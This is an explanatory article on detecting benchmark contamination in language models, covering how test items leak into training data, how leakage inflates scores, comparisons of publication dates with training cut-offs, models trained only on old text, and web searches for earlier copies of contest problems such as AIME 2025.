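# How to tell whether a benchmark task was new to an AI model

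## What a claim of generalisation asserts, and how test items reach training data

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, acquires its abilities from text. Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, first until it predicts that text well, and then until its answers and actions are the ones its developer wants. Developers and outside researchers test the finished model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks with reference answers, and report the share it gets right. A test item is one question or task together with its reference answer.

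A benchmark score is useful mainly as a sign of how a model would do on other questions. The 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, a widely used benchmark, already have answers, so a model that could answer only those would be useless. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. The margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy because the benchmark is only a sample from that population.

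A claim of generalisation belongs with the second reading and adds a condition. A model generalises when it uses what it learned in training to succeed at tasks that were not part of that training. The condition matters because a sample supports conclusions about a population only if the sampled questions are typical of it. If the model was trained on those questions, they are no longer typical, and a margin of error calculated from the answers will not account for the difference. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand.

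A reported generalisation result always rests on a novelty claim, which is that the test items were not in the model's training data. Developers often make this claim in half a sentence, and outsiders usually cannot check it. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can interpret an evaluation correctly without knowing how much the model trained on the test data. The linguist Anna Rogers went further in a keynote at *The First Data Contamination Workshop* (2024). Rogers argued that if the "emergent properties" of language models mean generalisation beyond the training data, researchers had not established that any existed and did not have the methodology to do so. The first point concerns the evidence available in 2024, but the point about methodology applies wherever the training data are closed.

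### Training data, exposure and contamination

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns from a very large body of text. Post-training follows, using worked examples, feedback and rewards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data in general terms, as is usual for a commercial developer: text from the open web, datasets that are either public or private, and synthetic data, which other models produce. Test items can enter at either stage. Post-training probably deserves more suspicion than it gets, because its datasets are smaller and closer in form to exam questions, and because capability improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites the international report of that name.

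Exposure means that a test item, its answer or a close variant appears in a model's training data. A held-out set is a group of test items deliberately kept out of training to prevent exposure. Definitions of "contamination" vary. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) first defines it as any overlap between training data and test data, but also records a stricter usage that excludes overlap with no effect on performance. Angulo and colleagues count prior exposure as contamination only if it lets a model get its score without using the ability the test is meant to show.

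The last of these is the most useful because it allows for tests of knowledge. A model can only be expected to answer a quiz on capital cities if it has read the capitals somewhere, so their presence in the training data doesn't spoil the quiz. A test of mathematical reasoning would be ruined if its answers were in the training data. It therefore helps to distinguish exposure, which is the presence of test material in the training data, from contamination, which is exposure that makes the score an unreliable measure of generalisation. Whether exposure counts as contamination depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

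### Four kinds of exposure

One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a list of lists into a single list. This exercise could get into training data in at least four ways.

A training document may contain a test item and its reference solution word for word, in which case a model can succeed by recall alone.

A training document may quote a test question without its solution. If the question is purely factual, this may be harmless because there is no answer to copy. But a paid contractor or another model can add the solution later by writing one out while preparing post-training data.

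**A reworded or translated copy.** Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a reworded copy of this item in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data. The copy has a different function name and a rephrased description, and its solution calls itself on each inner list, whereas the MBPP solution keeps a stack. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a text a semantic duplicate, meaning that its wording differs from the test item's but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that training on foreign-language versions of a test set raises scores on the English original. For borderline cases, Angulo and colleagues ask whether holding the benchmark out would have prevented the exposure. It would have for a paraphrase or translation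 of the item, so they class both with verbatim copies.

**Many tasks of the same type.** The training data may contain thousands of small exercises on Python lists, but not the one in the benchmark. The claim that this exercise is new to the model is then literally true.

Researchers disagree about whether that last kind spoils a score. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) counts it as contamination if the training examples come from roughly the same distribution as the test, as happens when someone splits a benchmark at random and trains on one half. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead treats any gain on other items from training on leaked ones as part of generalisation, which needs no correction. Spiesberger and colleagues take a position in between, using "shallow generalization" for cases where training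 on some of a benchmark's items raises the score on the rest of that benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

Much of this disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. A student who has worked through twenty years of past papers has not cheated, and their mark is good evidence that they can do next year's paper, but weaker evidence that they understand the subject. Similarly, if a model has practised heavily on logic-grid puzzles, its score is still evidence that it can solve new ones, but weaker evidence of a general ability to reason. To probe the difference, Angulo and colleagues suggest that testers choose, before scoring, a set of changes that should not matter, such as new names, altered numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, and then report the score with and without them.

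An answer can also reach the training data when the item itself does not, and keeping the items secret doesn't prevent this. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark built from published case reports. The reports are on the web, so a model trained on them can retrieve the associations they report. A newly written forecasting question has a similar problem if the training data run past the event, because the data can then include the outcome.

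### How test items get in

Web crawling is the most obvious way for test items to reach training data. Developers use programs to collect vast numbers of public pages, and benchmark authors put their files on public sites so that others can use them. Anthropic's crawler, according to the company's system card, skips pages that require a password or sign-in, so it would not collect a benchmark behind a login unless someone posted a copy publicly.

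Test items often end up online in the ordinary course of good research, and the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes several ways this happens. Researchers share notebooks containing the test set so that others can reproduce a result, and people copy the notebooks and upload them again. Blog posts and threads on the programming forum Stack Overflow quote a question to argue about the right answer, so the question and answer appear on the same page. Papers, technical reports and model documentation print sample items, sometimes with the reference answer and the model's response. The blog gives no counts, so it is evidence of how items spread but not of how often. None of these routes requires bad intent, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they are meant to, also considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith.

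Benchmark authors have tried to make crawled copies of their files easy to remove by placing a canary string, a unique random string, in every file. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, popularised the practice in 2022. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) explains that developers can filter out any document containing the string, and that outsiders can test whether a model assigns the string a suspiciously high probability, a sign that such documents got through. The filter misses a question that someone pastes into a forum without the string. The string also appears in documents that contain no test items, such as blog posts about evaluation. The forum post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, but this does not establish that either model trained on the tasks, because the string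 could have come from such blog posts.

Post-training data come from other sources. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's list for its Claude 4 models, which includes non-public data from third parties, work by data-labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data generated internally. A contractor with a quota of hard problems to write may borrow from a benchmark. A model that has memorised test items may reproduce them when a developer asks it for practice problems, and the next model is then trained on those items with no record of where they came from.

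Test items can reach training data even when a careful team tries to remove them. Olmo 3's developers ran the usual procedures for removing test items, but Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the developers reported scores, word for word in the model's reinforcement learning data. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards correct results. Outsiders could find the error only because the data were public, and the team has since fixed it.

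The last route is testing itself. Researchers who evaluate a commercial chatbot paste test items into it, and if the provider later trains on user conversations, those items become training data. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) calls this indirect data leaking and argues that it is worse than leakage through an ordinary web crawl, because the items are embedded in prompts, altered or cut short, which makes them hard to find later, and because they come with instructions on how to do the task. A developer's logs of its own earlier tests can also leak items if they end up in a training set.

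### What exposure does to a score

Suppose a fraction f of a benchmark's items was in the training data. The score is then a weighted average of two accuracies:

observed accuracy = f × p(seen) + (1 − f) × p(unseen)

Here p(seen) is the model's accuracy on the exposed items and p(unseen) is its accuracy on the others. For example, if f is 0.3, p(seen) is 0.95 and p(unseen) is 0.5, the observed accuracy is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.635. The model would get 50% on new items of this sort, but it scores 63.5% and ranks above an unexposed model whose true accuracy is 60%. Chai and colleagues derive a longer formula for cases where a tester tries to filter out the leaked items but misses some. With no filtering, it reduces to the one above.

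The inflation is f × (p(seen) − p(unseen)), here 13.5 points, so it is large only if many items leaked and exposure helped a lot with them. Measured gains from exposure range from zero to tens of points. An outside reader can't calculate the inflation from the published score alone, because the formula has three unknowns. With p(seen) fixed at 0.95, a published score of 63.5% is consistent with a true accuracy of 63.5% if nothing leaked, 50% if three items in ten leaked, and 32% if half did.

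Dropping leaked items from a benchmark does not always recover the model's true score, even when every one of them is known. Wei and colleagues show in simulations that this correction works when items leak at random but fails when leakage is correlated with difficulty. The invented figures below illustrate their reasoning. In each row, 30% of the items leaked, the model gets 95% of those right, and it would have scored 50% overall without any leak.

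| Which items leaked | Accuracy on leaked items without exposure | Accuracy on the other items | Observed score | Score after dropping leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 30% | 50% | 50% | 63.5% | 50% |
| The hard ones | 15% | 65% | 74% | 65% |
| The easy ones | 95% | 31% | 50% | 31% |

If the hard items leaked, the remaining ones are too easy and the corrected score is still 15 points too high. If the easy ones leaked, the model would have answered them anyway, so the only error comes from the correction, which makes the score too low. Both patterns are plausible, because people argue online about hard and quirky questions, while simple exercises have more near-copies in circulation.

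### What exposure does to a single success

Many claims of generalisation rest on one striking case rather than a score. The claim is that the model solved a puzzle nobody had ever published. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the strength of such a case depends on the puzzle being unpublished. In another illustrative example, an observer gives the model a 20% chance of having the ability before the test. A model that has the ability, or has seen the item, succeeds 90% of the time, and any other model succeeds 5% of the time.

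Let e be the chance that the item was in the training data, whether or not the model has the ability. A model without the ability then succeeds with probability q = e × 0.90 + (1 − e) × 0.05, and after one success the observer should believe in the ability with probability

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × q)

If the chance of exposure is 1%, q is 0.0585 and the belief that the model has the ability rises from 20% to about 79%. If the chance is 30%, q is 0.305 and the belief rises only to about 42%. The model gives the same answer in both cases, but in the second the observer should still think it more likely than not that the model lacks the ability.

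More successes may not help, because benchmarks tend to leak as whole files. If there is a 30% chance that all ten items leaked together, ten successes out of ten bring the belief that the model generalises to about 45%, hardly more than one success does. Ten successes would settle the question if each item had its own independent 30% chance of exposure. Checking whether the file leaked would be far more informative than testing an eleventh item.

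### Exposure without reliance

The opposite mistake is to treat proof of exposure as proof that the model cannot do the task. In the example above, a success on an item that was certainly in the training data leaves the belief unchanged at 20%, because the success is no longer evidence either way. A capable model would have solved the item anyway, and a model may retain nothing usable from a text that appeared only once in its training data.

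A case from April 2026 shows how hard it is to separate memorisation from reasoning in practice. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Some answers had leaked online and had probably entered the pretraining data. To estimate the effect, Anthropic ran the model without tools and with extended reasoning switched off, so that it had to answer from what it had learned in training. It scored 24.0%. That score may include answers the model reasoned out as well as ones it had memorised, because in some transcripts, which ran to more than 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), it worked through the possibilities from general knowledge. Among the shorter transcripts, 15.1% of answers were correct, and Anthropic took this as the better upper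 limit on memorisation.

The lower figure is a sensible estimate, though transcript length is a rough measure. A model can give a short correct answer from ordinary knowledge of the subject, or write a long derivation of an answer it already had. *Measuring what Matters* also warns of memorised partial answers, which would help a model with a problem but still leave it real work to do.

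## Comparing publication dates with training cut-offs

The simplest way to argue that a test item was new to a model is to compare the date the item first appeared with the model's training cut-off, the date after which no text is supposed to have entered its training data. If the item appeared after the cut-off, the model cannot have trained on it. An earlier date doesn't show that the model did train on it, because the developer may not have collected the item.

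The argument appeals to outsiders because it doesn't require access to the training data. It is valid if both dates are right, but an error in either date can make an old item look new.

### Errors in the cut-off

Some developers publish no cut-off. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of whether language models can judge the ordinary meaning of words, lists the cut-offs of GPT-2 and Ministral-8B as unknown and gives their release dates instead. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) do the same for their programming benchmark in *LiveCodeBench*. This is cautious because a model cannot have trained on text that appeared after its release, but testers lose the items published between the true cut-off and the release.

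Comparing dates works only for a fixed version of a model, and developers often keep a product's name when they replace the model behind it. *Prompting from the bench* lists a cut-off of December 2023 for GPT-4. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of GPT-4 with a cut-off of September 2021. A puzzle published in 2022 would be new to the earlier version but may have been in the later one's training data.

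Post-training can also bring in later text. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had trained on a small amount of data from after its cut-off, as Roberts and colleagues point out. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) puts the requirement in a formula. Let t(pre) be 1 if an item is in the pretraining data and 0 if not, and let t(ift) be the same for the examples used in instruction tuning, a part of post-training. The item's exposure is then

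t = max(t(pre), t(ift))

which is 0 only if both terms are 0. A single date for pretraining therefore doesn't support a novelty claim unless the developer also gives one for everything that came later.

A model that can search the web during a test can find material published after its training cut-off. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) switched search off for the tests in *Test of Time*. They also included models with downloadable weights, run by third parties, in case the commercial services were searching the web without disclosing it.

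### Cut-offs that differ within one corpus

Even an accurate cut-off describes only the newest text in the training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how much older the rest can be. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, and they call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cut-off for Wikipedia.

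Three models trained on a collection called the Pile had an effective cut-off of March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's effective cut-off was mid-2019. The researchers searched that data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases still contain many old pages. The usual removal of duplicates missed them because the versions differed slightly. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded all of wikipedia.org, but the model still learned Wikipedia text from copies on other sites.

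Old text in the training data does not weaken the claim that a later item is new. But inferring an undisclosed cut-off from what a model seems to know can give a date that is too early. Judged by its knowledge of Wikipedia, RedPajama appears to have a cut-off in 2019, although its training data run into 2023. Someone who relied on the 2019 date would call a 2021 puzzle new when it could have been in the training data.

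### Errors in the publication date

The first copy of a text is often older than its official publication date. An exam paper exists for months before the exam, and if someone leaks it, text that officially appeared in May could have been online in April. Contest setters also reuse ideas, sometimes without knowing it, and people post old problems on forums as if they were new. Editing a web page or changing its address can also give an old text a recent date.

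Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, collected problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum and dated each by its first post. They looked for runs of ten words that a problem shared with Numina, a training set released in July 2024. The overlap was 13.24% for posts from the first four months of 2023 and still 6.88% for posts from May to August 2024. The second figure is rough, because ten shared words can be a stock phrase and Numina's compilers could have picked up some of the May and June posts directly. Even so, a recent forum date doesn't guarantee that a problem is new, and Mahdavi and colleagues filter their test set for overlaps as well as by date.

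### Scores before and after the cut-off

If a contest publishes problems regularly over several years, some fall before a model's cut-off and some after. A tester can compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. A sharp drop at the cut-off suggests that the older problems, or their solutions, were in the training data.

The formula for inflated scores in the previous section also shows what the drop contains. If f, p(seen) and p(unseen) now refer to the older items, and p(new) is the accuracy on items from after the cut-off, then

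drop = f × (p(seen) − p(unseen)) + (p(unseen) − p(new))

The first term is the inflation from exposure, and the second is the change in difficulty. The comparison alone doesn't show whether a fall from 63.5% to 50% means that 30% of the older items leaked, as in the earlier example, or that nothing leaked and the new items are 13.5 points harder.

The best-known early case involved Codeforces, a website for programming contests. In March 2023 Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the site's easiest problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. If both groups had been equally easy for the model, the chance of all ten successes falling in the older group would have been 1 in 184,756, so luck is not a serious explanation. The difference could still have come from a change in what Codeforces rates as easy.

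Roberts and colleagues followed this up by testing GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before its training cut-off and 1,378 from after it. (They published the work again in 2024 as *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*) For each problem, they counted the mentions in public GitHub repositories as a rough measure of how many copies existed. They then estimated how that count related to the share of test cases GPT-4's program passed, controlling for the problem's difficulty rating.

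Before the cut-off, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case. This is a small difference, equivalent to a pass rate of about 51% instead of 50%. After the cut-off, the estimated difference in odds was zero, with a margin of 1.4% either way. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, the association before the cut-off was much larger, at 47.8% higher odds. GPT-4 solved none of the seventy-odd Project Euler problems from after the cut-off, so the association could not be measured for those problems.

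This is better evidence than a drop in the average. If newer problems were harder, GPT-4 would do worse on them, but that wouldn't explain why widely copied problems lost their advantage. Some of the results fit less well with the idea that GPT-4 had seen the older problems in training. It was no better at reproducing the titles of widely copied problems, and it was worse at reproducing their topic tags. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people rarely copy the tags along with a problem, and they accept that some unmeasured factor could explain both a problem's popularity and GPT-4's success on it.

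LiveCodeBench made it routine to compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cut-off. Jain and colleagues collected 511 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. They labelled each problem with its contest date, so anyone can score a model only on problems published after its cut-off. A 33-billion-parameter base model from DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September 2023, the month the model was released. GPT-4o's scores fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, and Jain and colleagues give that month as its cut-off.

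Rising difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop, because GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop over the same months. Results on AtCoder also stayed fairly stable for every model, except perhaps in May and June. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so the monthly figures are rough, but a fall from 60% to nearly zero is far larger than chance would produce.

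Mahdavi and colleagues made this comparison for olympiad-style mathematics. Their LiveAoPSBench automatically collects questions from the Art of Problem Solving forum, and every model they tested did worse on questions from 2024 than on those from 2023. Over 18 months, the declines ranged from 2.4% to 23.6%. This is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek result, because the forum's questions may have become harder. The wide range is some evidence that certain models had trained on the older questions, since all the models faced the same ones, but harder questions can also hurt some models more than others.

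More recent models show the pattern too. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared accuracy on forecasting questions settled before each model's cut-off with accuracy on later ones. Models were more accurate on the earlier questions, by between 5 percentage points (GPT-5.4 Mini) and 26 (Claude Sonnet). On the 94 clean questions (out of 208), Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, and the small, much older Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. With only 94 questions, some of that change must be noise, but a ranking on the full set would have been badly misleading.

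### Separating exposure from difficulty

People also take many of the contests used to test models, and their results give an independent measure of difficulty. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, used these results to check the 2024 papers of AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. It compared the scores of contestants at the same rank in different years. In a hypothetical case, contestants at a certain rank scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that scores 50% on the 2025 papers should then score about 60% on the 2024 ones. If it scores 75%, the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the extra 15 points.

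Most models scored 10% to 20% above the human line on AIME 2024, and QwQ-Preview-32B exceeded it by nearly 60%. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent university-run tournament. The MathArena team thinks HMMT problems are less likely to be in training sets. The team concluded that AIME 2024 was contaminated for most leading models and no longer suitable for measuring ability.

The method assumes that whatever makes an exam harder for people makes it equally harder for models. Each year also has only 30 AIME questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and the difference between two years has one of about 13. An excess of 10 points in one model could easily be luck. Most models show an excess, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same questions, and a few 2024 questions that happen to suit language models would raise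 all their scores. The result for QwQ-Preview-32B is much harder to explain in these ways, and the small gap on HMMT counts against the idea that older contests are simply easier for models.

Comparing scores before and after a cut-off can also miss real exposure. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had a model write 1,643 questions based on theorems in dated mathematics and physics papers, then tested eight models on them. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.19 points after the cut-off. When they blanked out words in the abstracts of the same papers and asked models to fill them in, most scores fell after the cut-off. They then took questions on which models were known to do worse after the cut-off and had a model reword them without changing the answers. On multiple-choice questions about dated news events, rewording reduced GPT-4o mini's drop after the cut-off from 7.6 points to 5.0 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's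 from 2.7 to 0.6. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about one point after the cut-off with the original wording but rose by 2.8 points with the new wording.

Rewording LiveCodeBench problems likewise removed the clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although the same programs still solved them.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues conclude that a model may have been exposed to test material even if its scores do not drop after the training cut-off. To confirm this, they used 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the model-written ones. On LiveCodeBench, the drop disappeared when the problems were reworded. This suggests, though they stress it less, that the models had been recalling the older problems by their wording, since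 later problems that were harder should have stayed harder after rewording.

Scores on factual questions can decline gradually even if no test item leaked. Web coverage of an event takes time to accumulate, so a model may do worse on recent facts because its training data contains less about them. In *AntiLeakBench* (2024), some models' scores began to fall before the cut-off, probably because the training data had little on the final months.

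Comparing old tasks with new ones can also mislead if the two groups come from different sources. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow online discussions, found that models did not do systematically better on threads from 2008 to 2018 than on threads from early 2026. But the old threads came from Stack Exchange and the new ones from Hacker News, so a difference between the sites could hide an effect of having seen the old threads in training, and the study does not rule out contamination.

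### Testing as soon as a contest is over

Testers can avoid most of the argument about cut-offs by running a model released before the problems were published, as long as nobody has updated it since. Testing soon after publication makes an update less likely and leaves little time for solutions to spread to places where a model with search could find them. *MathArena* runs models close to the competition date and marks any released after that date.

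MathArena included the Stanford Math Tournament of April 2025, whose organisers had not released the problems when the MathArena team wrote up its results. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88.7% at its highest effort setting, compared with 77.0% for the top 1% of human contestants. This is strong evidence that the model could solve new problems of a familiar type. It doesn't rule out that problems leaked before the contest or closely resembled older ones, and the team did find earlier versions of some AIME 2025 problems online.

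The 2025 US mathematical olympiad shows how narrow such a result can be. It requires full proofs, which two expert judges marked independently. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 10.1 points out of 42, below the human median of 15. It had scored 87.5% on that year's AIME, which requires only final answers. Both contests were recent, so comparing dates would not have revealed this gap. The comparison can show that a model had not seen an exam, but not how well it would do on other kinds of exam.

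### Models trained only on old text

Telling a model to forget what it learned after a certain date does not give it an earlier cut-off, which requires training a new model on older text. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of contamination in economic forecasting, cites evidence that models recall economic figures even when told to respect a historical boundary. It also cites a finding that a 52% gap remains between true ignorance and the results of instructing a model to ignore later knowledge.

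Several groups have built such models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Whole subjects are missing from its training data, which allows tests of generalisation that would be impossible with a modern model. Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on this corpus could write programs in Python, a language created decades later. Each prompt contained a few example programs, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

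The models solved some of the problems, and larger models solved more. All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. The evidence is weak, because the model had 100 attempts per problem and a working program to copy, and it needed to change only one character. But the model cannot have memorized the answer, a possibility that few tests of modern models can rule out.

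A model trained on old text could score low because scanned books are full of transcription errors. Levine and colleagues therefore trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. It is available for controlled comparisons in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection. The modern model scored higher on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

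Keeping later text out of the training data has proved difficult. Talkie can name the US president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed, and it can give a few facts about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues write that later text can get in through modern documents with wrong dates in their catalogue records, and through modern introductions or footnotes in old books. Modern transcription software can also add recent facts that are not on the old page.

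Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that their model, TypewriterLM, had information about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to particular volumes in the training data. Library records often date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 passed the date filter.

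Post-training is another source of leaks, because the example conversations it usually uses are modern. Levine and colleagues built their example conversations from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they used current Claude models to judge answers and to hold practice conversations. After this process, a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter and limited their training answers to words from the historical source passage and a short list of function words.

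Luo and colleagues measured what had leaked by asking several historical models about events from 1700 to 2025. The conversational version of talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of events before its cut-off and 0.9% of those after it (about nine of 1,025). The two versions of TypewriterLM trained to follow instructions each did so for about 20% of events before the cut-off, and for 0.3% and 0.6% of those after it. These leak rates are probably too low, since a model that cannot recall most of the events it was meant to learn about will also fail to recall much of what leaked.

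How much a leak of later text matters depends on the test. An article about Roosevelt will not teach a model Python, but a journal volume from the 1960s might contain a computer program. For the coding test, searching the corpus for program code would therefore be more informative than asking the model about presidents.

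## Searching the web for earlier copies of a puzzle or problem

A newly released exam can contain questions that were already online. In February 2025, *MathArena* published several models' scores on the first of that year's two AIME exams the day after it was held. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, had expected the smaller models to score barely above zero, but they scored between 25% and 50%. He found it hard to believe that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could solve such problems when it couldn't multiply three-digit numbers. He used Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research agent, to look for similar problems, and it found the exam's first question on Quora. *MathArena* also credits him with finding earlier versions of two other questions on Mathematics Stack Exchange.

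The first question asks for the sum of all integer bases b greater than 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. In base b, "17" means b + 7 and "97" means 9b + 7, and

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

so b + 7 divides 9b + 7 exactly when it divides 56. Since b is greater than 9, b + 7 is at least 17, and the only divisors of 56 that large are 28 and 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and the answer is 70.

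Judging by its web address, the Quora question asks which bases b make 9b + 7 divisible by b + 7. This is the same problem with the first step already done, so a model that had learned the Quora answer would have had almost nothing left to work out. But the solution takes three lines and uses a standard trick, so a model could also have found it after ordinary training on divisibility problems.

Papailiopoulos thought the match was too unlikely to be a coincidence. That is debatable, because the number of short problems about small whole numbers is limited and people have been posting them online for decades. The same search would probably find earlier versions of the easy questions on any exam. A better test would compare small models' scores on the problems with earlier copies to their scores on equally hard problems without them. Papailiopoulos was sympathetic to the argument that success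 on near-copies is still generalisation, but he would not rule out that reinforcement learning had improved the models' recall as well as their mathematical skills.

The MathArena team responded by running its own search, also with Deep Research. It found similar versions online of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. The team says that these are mostly easier problems and do not affect the overall results. This is true for strong models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.7% at high effort, or 26 problems out of 30. Even if it recalled the answers to all eight, it solved 18 of the other 22, or 82%. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20%, or six problems, and all six could in principle be among the eight. MathArena's response therefore does not settle Papailiopoulos's question about small models. The team has published every model's responses, so anyone could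 check.

Matches labelled "similar form" also vary widely in how close they are. The second question on the second AIME paper asks which positive integers n make 3(n + 3)(n² + 9) divisible by n + 2. MathArena matched it to a Stack Exchange question of the same type with different numbers. The same method solves both. In the AIME question, substituting n = −2 into the product gives 39, so n + 2 must divide 39. A model that had only memorised the earlier answer would get the AIME question wrong, because the answers differ. To solve it, the model must apply a known method to new numbers, which is a limited form of generalisation.

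*AI did well on the 2025 AIME*, a problem-by-problem review, suggests why near-copies are so common. It argues that AIME problems need one or two relatively standard ideas and a great deal of care in carrying them out. Standard ideas appear in many places, and a model can learn them without seeing the exam question. According to the review, the 2025 results eased some worries about contamination.

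### How to search

Pasting the question into a search engine is not enough. The Quora version shares hardly any wording with the AIME question, so a search for the exam's text could easily miss it. A more careful search has several steps:

1. Search for exact phrases. Put an unusual run of six to ten words in quotation marks, then try another run from later in the problem, because people who repost a problem often rewrite the opening.
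2. Search for distinctive numbers and names together with a word for the subject. This finds copies with new wording but misses copies with new numbers. The sixth AIME problem has a trapezoid of area 72 around a circle of radius 3, while the version MathArena found on a tutoring site has an area of 510 and a radius of 10.
3. Search for paraphrases, including the problem as it looks after the first step of the solution. "b + 7 divides 9b + 7" is a much better query for the Quora page than anything in the exam paper.
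4. Translate the problem and repeat the search in other languages, especially those with a strong tradition of contests or puzzle books.
5. Search specialist sites directly, such as Art of Problem Solving, the Stack Exchange sites, puzzle forums, tutoring sites and collections of past exams. Search scanned books too, since many puzzles are older than the web.
6. Date each match. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine shows when it first saved a page. The Common Crawl index shows whether and when that archive's crawler collected a given address. People look pages up in this index by address and not by content, so it helps only after another step has found the page.
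7. Keep a record of the queries, languages, sites and search engines, the date of the search, and the reasons for accepting or rejecting each near match.

It's best to search before publishing the problem, because discussion of the new version soon crowds older copies out of the search results. If the problem is still secret, the tester should also check whether the search service keeps queries or trains models on them.

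### What a match shows, and what its absence shows

An earlier copy shows that the problem was available for training, but the model's developer may not have collected the page or may have filtered it out. Exposure is more likely if Common Crawl captured the page before the model's training cut-off, but developers discard much of that archive.

Finding no copy is weak evidence that none exists. Search engines index only part of the web and show only some of what they index. A forum may have deleted a thread after crawlers copied it, and a photograph of an exam paper may contain no searchable text. Some training data were never on the public web, including problems that developers buy from contractors. An empty search is more reassuring if such searches rarely miss copies that exist, and researchers have measured how often they do for multiple-choice questions.

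### An automated search and its error rate

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks. To check for contamination, it sends each question and its correct answer to a search engine. A language model then reads the results and judges whether the question appears there exactly or almost exactly. A page that contains only the relevant fact does not count. The toolkit uses the web as a stand-in for training data, on the assumption that a question found online is probably in at least one model's training set.

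To test the method, a researcher looked for 229 questions by hand on four search engines and found 123 of them, or 54%. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and were deliberately chosen to include both some that an initial run had flagged and some that it had not, so 54% is not a typical rate. The best combination, Google's search service with GPT-5 as the judge, agreed with the human labels on 71% of the questions.

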